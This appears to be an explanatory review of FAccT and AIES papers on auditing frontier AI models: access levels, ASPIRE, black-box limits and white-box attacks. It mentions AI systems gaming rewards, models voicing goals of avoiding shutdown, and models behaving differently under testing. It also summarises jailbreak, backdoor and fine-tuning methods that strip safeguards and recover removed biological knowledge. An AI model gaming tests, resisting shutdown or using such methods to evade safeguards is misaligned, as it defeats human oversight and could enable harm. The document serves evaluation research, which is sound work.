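# Audits, access and evaluation of frontier AI models in papers at FAccT and AIES, 2023 to 2026

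## The two conferences and the terms of AI auditing

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against a stated claim or standard, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike or that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES) have become the main peer-reviewed venues for research on AI's ethics and social effects, including audits. Both are annual and first met in 2018, when most of the systems under discussion did a single job, such as recognising a face or scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and from 2023 on some authors at both conferences turned to the general-purpose models behind products like it. They argued about what outside auditors need to see, what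 developers should publish, who should run the tests and whether the tests are sound.

### Who publishes there, and how

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, runs FAccT and shares AIES with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2026) describes AIES as one of its flagship conferences. Both programmes include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The AIES programme co-chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy, according to its call for papers (AIES, 2026). Employees of companies that build AI also help to run both conferences, which publish papers on auditing such companies. FAccT's 2026 call for papers lists a Google researcher among the four programme chairs, and an IBM researcher co-chaired AIES in 2025.

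In computer science, a paper in peer-reviewed proceedings ranks with a journal article, but law and philosophy journals may refuse a paper that has already appeared elsewhere. Both conferences therefore offer two routes. An archival paper appears in full in the proceedings. A non-archival paper goes through the same review, and its authors present it at the conference, but the proceedings include only an abstract. At AIES, the authors add a link to the full text and must keep it working for at least two years. Most FAccT authors have chosen the archival route, but anyone who searches only the full-text proceedings will miss some of the legal and philosophical work.

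Submission deadlines also matter, because models change quickly. The 2026 deadlines were January 13 for FAccT, held in June, and May 21 for AIES, held in October. Unless authors added experiments during revision, the newest model a paper could cover was about five months old when the paper was presented. The arguments often circulate earlier, since AIES accepts papers already posted as preprints.

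### Growth since 2023

AIES stayed small for its first six years, then tripled in size over the next two. The organisers' counts below come from *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (AIES, 2025), and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Submissions | Acceptances | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% |
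| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% |

The 2025 figure of 748 excludes a few papers that the chairs rejected before review. The table shows a lower acceptance rate in 2023 than in 2025, although the conference co-chairs called the 2025 selection "the most competitive" so far. The programme grew because the conference received far more papers. The review committee grew from 139 people in 2023 to 690 in 2025.

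FAccT is the larger of the two. In their account of the 2026 review, its programme chairs reported 985 submissions, up from 812 in 2025 (FAccT, 2026). They rejected 52 at the outset for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity. They accepted 109 of the remaining 933 in the first round and sent another 304 back for revision, a new step that year. They then accepted 216 of the revised papers, for a total of 325, a third of all submissions.

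Of the 325 papers, 115 listed "evaluations and evaluation practices" as their main area, more than any of the other five options. The next largest area, people's experiences and interactions with computer systems, had 78, and law and policy had 30. The evaluations area includes audits of datasets, algorithms and applications of every kind, for fairness and privacy as well as safety, and studies of a system's cultural or environmental impact, so the 115 should not be read as a count of papers on the most capable models.

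AIES covers an equally wide range of topics, and work on frontier models is one part of a large and varied literature. Smith (2026), in *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?*, listed six paper sessions for the October meeting in Malmö. One was "Auditing and evaluating AI", and the others dealt with bias, work and education, law, health care, and human vulnerability. One volume of the proceedings, which AAAI (2026) published the day before the conference opened, includes an interview study on the use of evaluations in AI governance alongside papers on errors in property records and the sameness of AI-generated music.

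### What an audit meant before ChatGPT

Before 2023, an audit at these conferences usually meant a test for discrimination, often run by outsiders without the company's help. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented at FAccT's first meeting in 2018. They ran photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries through three companies' commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a face. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only enough access to submit pictures and read the answers. A year later, at AIES, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all of them had improved. Two products that the first audit had not covered, from Amazon and Kairos, did much worse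 than those three on darker-skinned women. That comparison is suggestive evidence that public exposure can change a product even when its maker never agreed to an audit.

Researchers applied the same approach to policing, advertising and hiring, sometimes in papers published elsewhere. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into a predictive-policing algorithm. The algorithm would have sent patrols disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread far more evenly. Muhammad Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought Facebook ads and found that the platform showed job and housing ads to audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser had not requested such targeting. A company that screened job candidates did cooperate,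 letting Christo Wilson and colleagues examine its source code for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 FAccT paper. In most of this work, the auditor had a fairly clear idea of what would count as a bad result, namely different outcomes or error rates for different groups of people.

### Definitions

A general-purpose model is harder to audit in this way because it has no single task on which to compare error rates, and some of the harms that worry people most have not yet been observed at scale. The vocabulary also became less precise as more people began to test such models. FAccT's call for papers, for example, lists "audits or evaluations" without distinguishing them. The difference matters for what follows, so the main terms need definitions.

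A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are near the highest of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. A frontier model from 2023 no longer counts as one in 2026.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a system or a developer against a stated claim or standard, and may use evaluations as evidence. Suppose a tester gives a model a hundred hacking exercises and it completes sixty. This is an evaluation, and its result alone doesn't show whether the model is safe to release. If the developer has claimed that the model's hacking ability is below a certain level, checking that claim is an audit. The auditor would want the score, but would also ask who chose the exercises, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and whether they tested the version on sale.

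A third party is a person or body that neither builds the model nor belongs to the company that does. The term covers university researchers working on their own initiative, government institutes and firms that the developer pays as contractors, so a third party can be less independent than the term may suggest.

Auditors also differ in how much they can see. The scale below uses the term "weights" for the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model responds.

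- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access: the auditor can inspect and use the weights, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes from an input) and the gradients (measures of how small changes would alter the result), and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
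- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees information about how people made and used the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

The first three types can be ranked by how much access to the model they give. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could read a company's internal test results with or without access to the model. *Gender Shades* was a black-box audit. Whether black-box access is enough to audit a frontier model became a subject of dispute at FAccT in June 2024.

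### The frontier-safety agenda

While the two conferences were growing, a separate body of work developed on the risk that frontier models could cause disasters. Its most official summary is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the new one leaves to other bodies.

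FAccT's 2026 call for papers invites work on red-teaming (testing a system for weaknesses by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully), threat models and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", but it rules out work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". How much this excludes depends on how it is interpreted. A test of whether a current model can help with a cyberattack concerns something real, even if the catastrophe that prompted the test has never happened. An essay on how people might lose control of a future system is more likely to be excluded. The AIES call has no such exclusion and lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" among its topics.

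The two communities overlap more than their statements of scope suggest. Shalaleh Rismani, a core writer of the 2026 safety report, had a paper on AI ethics evaluations at AIES in 2025. Kush Varshney, who co-chaired that conference, informally reviewed the safety report.

The frontier-safety agenda, in the sense the term has from here on, consists of ten lines of work on catastrophic risk from frontier models:

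1. External access: what people outside the company can see and do when they examine a model.
2. Reporting and disclosure: what developers publish about their models, and how outsiders report flaws and get a response.
3. Dangerous-capability evaluations: tests of whether a model could give serious help with, or itself carry out, acts such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons.
4. Tests for deception and for models that recognise they are being tested: ways to find out whether a model misleads people, or behaves better under examination than in use.
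5. Companies' safety frameworks and safety cases: a framework is a developer's plan for managing risks as its models grow more capable, and a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.
6. Internal deployment and automated AI research: oversight of models that a company uses in-house, including models that help to build their successors.
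7. Security of model weights: protection against theft, since whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
8. Monitoring of agents: keeping track of AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.
9. International agreements and control of computing power: treaties and other deals between states, and limits on the chips and data centres needed to train frontier models.
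10. Loss of human control: the study and prevention of situations in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Bengio and colleagues directly support four of these items. They devote a section to loss of control. They report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because earlier tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons, and that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. They also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". The other six items are mostly ways to check or contain the same risks. The list omits labour markets and human autonomy, which Bengio and colleagues include among their emerging risks.

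Access and documentation had a ready audience at FAccT and AIES, because an auditor looking for racial bias wants them as much as one looking for weapons knowledge. The security of model weights has no obvious counterpart in the older audits, which treated the company's secrecy as an obstacle.

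## 2023: the first papers after ChatGPT

Papers for FAccT's June 2023 conference in Chicago were due on February 6, according to ACM FAccT's *Important Dates*, so authors had about ten weeks to write a response to ChatGPT. Many of the accepted papers on general-purpose models continued the conference's older work on bias. The contents list *FAccT 2023*, from the computer-science bibliography dblp, includes papers on stereotypes in AI-generated images, on disabled people's views of language models, and on how such models write about transgender and non-binary people. None of the titles mentions an audit of a company that builds general-purpose models. Three papers took up questions that such audits would later depend on: how much of a model its developer lets outsiders see, what could go wrong when AI systems act on their own, and whether the law should regulate a model or its uses.

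### Six ways to release a model

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access, based on the generative systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The levels range from systems the public may not know exist to systems anyone can download, along with everything that went into making them.

| Level | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
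| Fully closed | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Only what the developer publishes, which may be its best samples |
| Gradual or staged | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Whatever the current stage allows |
| Hosted | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Responses to what they type into the developer's website or app |
| Cloud-based (API) | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Responses to queries sent by their own software, and sometimes the effects of fine-tuning |
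| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights, on their own computers, with or without the safety filters |
| Fully open | BigScience's BLOOM, EleutherAI's GPT-J | The weights, plus the training data, code and documentation |

Hosted access is a form of black-box access. Downloading a model gives white-box access if the auditor has the hardware to run it. A fully open release also provides much of the information that an auditor would get from outside-the-box access.

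Each step towards openness makes audits and independent research easier and misuse harder to control. A company that offers only an API can watch for suspicious activity and block users. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can disable the content filters, and the company has no reliable way to know what they do next. Solaiman also doubted that openness alone would produce good audits, because few tools existed for examining datasets as large as those used to train generative models.

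Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it describes a timetable rather than an amount of access. It can also go wrong, as when the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company began offering hosted access.

A bigger problem for auditing is that the scale mainly describes what a developer gives its users. A developer could keep a model closed to the public and still let a few vetted auditors inspect its weights. Solaiman did discuss "gated" release to selected people, but warned that they might pass downloaded files on to others. The distinction between public and auditor access mattered more as models improved. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters (another word for weights) were mostly near the open end of the scale, while large companies tended to close their more powerful ones. Outsiders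 therefore had the least access to the models with the most capabilities to check. Later work on auditing kept the idea of levels of access, but defined them by what an auditor can inspect, regardless of what the public gets.

### Harms from systems that act

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, asked researchers on fairness and accountability to prepare for AI that pursues goals with little human direction. The 22 authors, most of them at the University of Cambridge, didn't try to draw a line between agents and mere tools. They named four characteristics that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and which make it more agentic, especially in combination:

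- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic. A factory robot may run for months without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because it follows a fixed routine and affects only the product in front of it.

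Chan and colleagues expected companies to build more agentic systems because these would need less paid human labour and might find solutions that people had missed. They thought armed forces had a similar motive, scientists would enjoy the prestige, and there was little regulation to prevent it. They also thought agency might emerge as models grew, without anyone designing it.

The first harms they expected were slow and spread across many people. For example, a video recommendation system trained to maximise engagement over months has an incentive to change what its users want, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to keep watching. Each recommendation might look harmless on its own. The second group of harms concerned power. People might hand over more and more decisions because each handover made sense on its own, then find that they couldn't correct the systems or understand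 their plans. Alternatively, the few companies able to train the largest models might gain control over even more of society.

The third group consisted of harms that nobody had yet identified, and the four characteristics matter most here. A designer who specifies a goal but no method can't foresee every way a system might pursue it. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a system trained to maximise its score left the course and drove in circles indefinitely, because circling earned more points than finishing. In finance or health care, the same kind of mistake could be disastrous. There was less evidence for the most alarming possibility, that a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Chan and colleagues cited an experiment in which language models with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) more often expressed goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding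 shutdown, but they warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

Some of the readers Chan and colleagues wanted to reach objected to describing machines as having agency, arguing that such language hides the people responsible for the machines. Chan and colleagues replied that humans remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Others had argued that deployed AI often doesn't work, which might discourage buyers from trying more ambitious systems. Chan and colleagues replied that hype and investment had overcome such failures before. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, which supports the group's prediction that systems would become appreciably more agentic even without a technical breakthrough.

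Auditors usually examine systems already in use, which Chan and his co-authors thought might be too late for an agent. They suggested simulations and small trials before release, but cautioned that a trial in which nothing went wrong would not prove a system safe. They also suggested limits on computing power and a ban on highly agentic systems in sectors such as energy and the military. By June 2023, then, two items on the frontier-safety agenda, loss of human control and control of computing power, had reached FAccT in a paper addressed to researchers who studied discrimination. Agents have since become common in office work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites the paper, examines how software developers supervise the agents they use, and Chan went on to propose ways of monitoring agents.

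At the same conference, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) proposed three layers of duties in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* and argued that regulation should concentrate on high-risk applications rather than on the pre-trained model itself. Chan and colleagues had objected that rules tied to particular uses would miss a system that was dangerous in itself and widely useful. The European Union agreed on its AI Act in December 2023, with the strictest requirements for high-risk uses, as *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes, but the Act also puts duties directly on developers of general-purpose models.

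### A language model that helps people test language models

By August, when AIES met in Montréal, generative AI was central to the programme. The guide from AIES (2023) lists an opening keynote on the "deployment rush" and a panel on the hype, hope and harm around large language models. Only one of the contributed papers in dblp's *AIES 2023* has "auditing" in its title.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) improved an auditing tool called AdaTest. A person gives AdaTest a few test sentences, a language model proposes similar ones, and the person judges how the system under test handles them. Users had little control over what the language model proposed. The new version, AdaTest++, let users ask for tests in plain English, showed all the topics they had covered as a tree, and added a "Not sure" label for cases where no answer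 was clearly right. Rastogi and colleagues also watched six researchers look for failures. Each had more than seven years' experience studying the social effects of algorithms. Rastogi and colleagues turned these researchers' habits into reusable prompts for less experienced auditors.

Six employees of a technology company then each tried the tool for half an hour. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's Azure software that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, which also suggested their tests.

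They found failures on 26 topics. Azure's software rated "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence with "poor" as negative. It rated several neutral statements about female priests as negative. The GPT-3 bot invented restaurants in Seattle, failed at simple arithmetic, and told one participant that there was "no scientific proof that the Earth is round". Some of the failures, such as those on Catholicism, abortion and gun control, had received little attention in earlier research.

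Each participant found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. Users of the original AdaTest had found between 0.6 and 2 a minute in earlier studies, though on simpler tasks, so there is no sign that the new version was faster. The study also had no comparison group. It does show that people without research training can find varied failures quickly. They relied heavily on the language model, which generated 80% of the failing tests for Azure and 64% of those for GPT-3.

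It also showed how such testing can mislead. One participant asked for sentences biased against Mormons but never tried unbiased sentences about them, so couldn't tell whether the software was reacting to the bias or to the mere mention of Mormons. Two of the three participants who questioned the bot didn't save the arithmetic problems it got right. Failures collected this way are weak evidence of how often a system fails. By the definitions used here, the exercise was closer to red-teaming than to an audit, since nobody was checking a stated claim. The Azure half was also not third-party work, since four of the five authors worked at Microsoft Research.

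Researchers have continued to pair human auditors with AI. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of shopping chatbots with 71 auditors, found that AI help made attacks succeed more often but also made auditors rely more on the AI's assessments and reports.

### ASPIRE: what outside scrutiny would ask of a company

Rastogi's participants needed only ordinary access to GPT-3 from OpenAI. Later that year, in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked what developers would have to provide for outsiders to check the most capable models properly. Eight of the ten authors belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper's premise is that developers know most about their models but may have reasons to conceal faults or avoid looking for them. They gave the example of tobacco companies, which hid evidence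 of harm for about fifty years. Their framework, ASPIRE, is named after its six requirements: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

Under *access*, a company would have to let outsiders query the model automatically, see the probabilities behind its answers and fine-tune it. They would also need the "base" version without its safety training, older and smaller versions for comparison, information about the training data, and the results of internal tests. Some might need the model's internal activations, although Anderljung and colleagues thought the methods for using these were still at an early stage. Most of this could happen through a controlled interface, so a company could give auditors deep access without handing over the weights or releasing the model to the public.

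A *searching attitude* is mainly required of the auditors, who should try to break the model and look for capabilities that nobody suspects. Standard tests are not enough, because they go out of date and a company can tune a product to pass them, as Volkswagen did with emissions. The company would have to promise not to sue or punish people who probe its model in good faith, and it might face several competing teams, each paid for the flaws it exposed.

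*Proportionality* would mean more scrutiny for models that are more capable, more novel in design or likely to reach more people. Nobody knows a model's capabilities before testing it, so regulators would set the initial level of scrutiny from a forecast based on earlier models. If a model turned out more capable than forecast, the company would have to do more testing than it had planned for.

Companies would have to give up the most to meet the requirement of *independence*, which Anderljung and colleagues took from a paper on outside audits that Raji and others presented at AIES in 2022. A developer would have to give up some control over who examines the model, what they are paid, which questions they ask and how, how much they see, and what happens to the findings. Control of any one of these can be enough to compromise an audit. For example, a developer that decides on access can block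 any test it doesn't want run. Developers would also have to drop restrictive confidentiality agreements.

*Resources* include computing credits, pay high enough to attract leading experts, and, most importantly, time. The proposal called for at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming before the release of any frontier model (the time GPT-4 had spent in evaluation before its release), and longer as the risks grew. This would probably be the most burdensome demand on the list for a company racing its competitors. The funding requirement is also in tension with independence, because the developer is supposed to supply the money without controlling who gets it, and ASPIRE does not settle who should hold it in between.

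The last requirement, *expertise*, would oblige a company to admit more than one kind of examiner, because no single team knows enough about language models, discrimination and pathogens. The necessary knowledge of biological weapons may exist only in a few government bodies, so governments would have to supply some of the examiners.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted this scrutiny to start before training, when it could still affect whether a company built the model, and to continue after release, when it might lead to a recall. They supported the six requirements largely with cases from other industries, such as the auditors who deferred to Enron and the rushed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. These cases make the requirements plausible, but they can't show which requirements matter most for AI or whether six months is the right figure. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that even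 good scrutiny would miss some risks and could leave people falsely reassured.

The proposal appeared at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The venue is weak evidence that its authors preferred a machine-learning audience to FAccT or AIES, because the text discusses company policies from September 2023, after both conferences had met. Still, the related work it cites also appeared outside those conferences. A proposal for testing models for extreme risks was a preprint, a scheme for auditing language models was in the journal *AI and Ethics*, and a study of access for outside researchers was a technical report from Oxford. Anyone who followed only the proceedings of the two ethics conferences in 2023 would have missed most of the discussion about auditing frontier developers. Later papers at FAccT and AIES took up several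 of ASPIRE's requirements separately, beginning with access.

### What was missing at the end of 2023

Outside scrutiny still depended largely on the developers' goodwill. Fifteen companies had signed voluntary White House commitments that included external red-teaming, and Britain had given a new government taskforce £100 million to arrange neutral risk assessments. Some developers invited outsiders to test their models. ASPIRE raised the question of who should receive the outsiders' findings but did not answer it.

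The titles in the two conferences' proceedings also include no dangerous-capability evaluation. The nearest was a paper at AIES by Peter Henderson and colleagues on making models harder to adapt for harmful purposes. Rastogi and colleagues did their hands-on testing on GPT-3, a model from 2020. Solaiman and Anderljung had both described kinds of access in detail, but neither had systematically compared what an auditor could find with each kind. Without that comparison, a developer could argue that an ordinary API was enough for an audit.

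## June 2024: the case that black-box access is not enough

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which they presented at FAccT in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024.

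Nine of the 21 authors were at MIT. The others included Alan Chan, the first author of the 2023 FAccT paper on agents, and Benjamin Bucknall, who had helped write ASPIRE. Three worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and therefore has a stake in how much access evaluators get. The paper reviews existing research, with 355 references, and includes no new experiments.

Casper and colleagues concluded that audit reports should state what access auditors had and what methods they used, because readers can't interpret the results without that information. They also concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than queries alone, so anyone who wants more scrutiny should give auditors more access. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that black-box access is "insufficient", but whether that is true depends on what the audit is supposed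 to establish.

As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had involved only queries and limited documentation. Casper and his co-authors worried that this would become a regulatory standard. They also thought weak audits could do harm by leading people to trust systems that nobody had examined properly. Some of this background is now out of date. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI, which they had cited as one of the policies relying on good audits. The EU has since adopted its AI Act, and some developers now let selected outsiders see more than a model's answers.

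### What each kind of access allows

The terms black-, grey- and white-box come from software testing. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access and an intermediate category, "de facto white-box" access. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on another model, search by trial and error |
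| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as output probabilities | All of the above, with the probabilities to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model through an interface, without copying its weights | All of the above, plus searches that use gradients, changes to activations, interpretability and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The model itself | The same techniques, and copying the weights |
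| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Check the developer's methods and data, and design tests that complement the developer's own |

Grey-box access can include a model's internal activations, but the comparison assumes the auditor sees only the probabilities, so interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) does not appear in the grey-box row.

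The de facto category matters most for policy. An auditor with this access can run every test that someone holding the weights can run, but can't take the weights away. Fear of theft is therefore a much weaker reason for a company to refuse these tests than to refuse to hand over the weights.

Outside-the-box access can't replace the other kinds, because an auditor can't query the model with documents alone. The categories of access have also been useful well beyond frontier models. *Access Denied* (2025) applies them to fairness audits of algorithms and attributes many disputes over such audits to how little the auditors could see.

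### What 10,000 clean answers can prove

Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs that a language model might receive. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that possible strings of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) outnumber the particles in the known universe. So auditors have to guess where the failures are. Research that Casper and colleagues cited shows that such guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), inputs with small but damaging alterations, and backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a planted trigger appears.

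Basic statistics show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 requests independently from the kinds that users send, and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10000}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10000} \approx \frac{3}{10000}$$

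If the failure rate were any higher, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $n$ trials without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

At a rate of three failures in 10,000, a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail on 300,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million answers without a failure.

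The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular six-digit code. Ordinary requests would almost never include it, and an auditor who suspected such a code and tried 10,000 different ones would have only a 1% chance of finding it. People who want to misuse a model also choose their prompts deliberately, so those prompts may not resemble the ones tested.

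Casper and colleagues correctly noted that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. But having the weights doesn't improve the bound by itself. An auditor who runs the same 10,000 prompts on a private copy of the model, and only records whether each answer is bad, gets the same one. Extra access helps if it lets the auditor choose better inputs or learn more from each one.

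Output probabilities alone can partly achieve this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, addressed the mismatch between test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries and products that receive billions a day. They calculated how likely each query was to produce the harmful output, rather than marking it as passed or failed, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities, since much of the risk comes from a few especially effective queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the tests on misuse. In their tests of the single worst query, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use, so it would not find the six-digit code.

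### Other limits of queries

A commercial chatbot usually has several parts, such as a model and separate filters that block certain questions or answers. With black-box access, an auditor sees only their combined effect. If the product refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model would have refused without the filters. This matters if someone later steals the model's weights, or if the company sells the model without the filters.

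Results also depend on how testers write their questions, and a company can tune a model to pass a known test, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned. A system may satisfy a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Casper and colleagues also cited research by Rylan Schaeffer and others on how some prompt-based tests had misled people about new abilities in language models. That example is less persuasive as an argument about access, because a badly designed test can also mislead an auditor who has the weights.

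The paper makes a stronger case about explanations. In some places, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to know the reasons for it. An auditor who can only query the system can look for those reasons by changing a detail in the input, such as an applicant's income, and seeing whether the decision changes. Studies cited in the paper found that such methods often fail to identify what caused the decision. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) had shown that a company could produce innocent-looking explanations for an unfair system, which they called fairwashing. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons it gives tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

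The last limit is that queries can reveal a fault but offer few clues to its cause, so a developer may train the model on the examples that failed without fixing the cause. This argument shows why white-box work is useful to a developer, but it's less relevant to an outside auditor who only has to decide whether a claim is true.

### Searching with gradients

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures systematically. The auditor can start with a score that rises as the model gets closer to a particular bad output. The gradient of the score shows which small changes to the input would raise it fastest. The auditor makes those changes, calculates the gradient again, and repeats.

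An auditor limited to queries can only estimate the gradient, one direction at a time. If the input consists of $d$ numbers, the auditor queries the model once with the original input $x$, then once more for each number after changing it by a small amount $h$. The estimated slope for number $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

where $f$ is the score and $e_i$ indicates that only number $i$ changes. The whole gradient takes $d + 1$ queries. An auditor with white-box access runs the model forwards once to get the score and backwards once to get all $d$ slopes together.

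A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Estimating one gradient by changing one number at a time would take 150,529 queries, or more than four hours at ten queries a second. A search of 100 steps would take about 15 million queries, compared with 100 forward and 100 backward passes with white-box access. An auditor can use fewer queries by changing many numbers at once in random directions, but the estimate is rougher. Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box methods are inefficient substitutes for a calculation that is trivial with white-box access.

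The advantage of white-box access is clearest for images, where white-box attacks dominate the research. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the gradient can only suggest which substitutions to try. If a chatbot returns only text, the auditor also has no score from which to estimate the gradient.

Testers can also search for a language model's failures without gradients, such as by writing prompts by hand or having a second language model write them. Casper and his co-authors acknowledged that some of these methods were among the most effective. They argued that gradients are useful because they help find different failures, often triggered by gibberish-looking strings that a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to try.

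Two of the studies the paper cites support white-box access less strongly than they might seem to. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find prompts that bypassed the safeguards of open models, and the same prompts also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers had only black-box access to those two products, so an auditor could do the same with a freely downloadable model and no help from the developer. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat a superhuman Go-playing system. They could see the outputs of its neural network but didn't use its weights, which is closer to grey-box access.

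White-box access also lets an auditor change a model's activations directly, without searching for an input that would produce the same change. Activations represent more abstract concepts than individual words or pixels do, so some failures may be easier to find there. If a model behaves well despite such changes, the auditor has more reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar inputs. In 2024, the evidence for this came from image models.

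### Fine-tuning

Developers train models to withhold dangerous or offensive material, but the knowledge often remains. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should use fine-tuning to look for such dormant abilities. Other people may also be able to bring out these abilities if the weights leak, or if the developer publishes them or sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

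This argument for white-box access has held up better than the paper's others. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways, five that changed only the model's input and six that changed its weights or activations.

The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice test correctly. After the most successful of the eight removal methods, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best attack through the input raised the score to only 28%, so an auditor limited to queries might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the weights or activations raised the score to 66%.

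Across the experiment, fine-tuning recovered more than the input attacks did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what a new kind of prompt might achieve. Models that were vulnerable to changes in their activations also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks, which extended the earlier finding on image models to language models. The experiment is limited as evidence about commercial products because the model was small for its time, and knowledge that returns after fine-tuning may still be out of reach for someone who can only type prompts.

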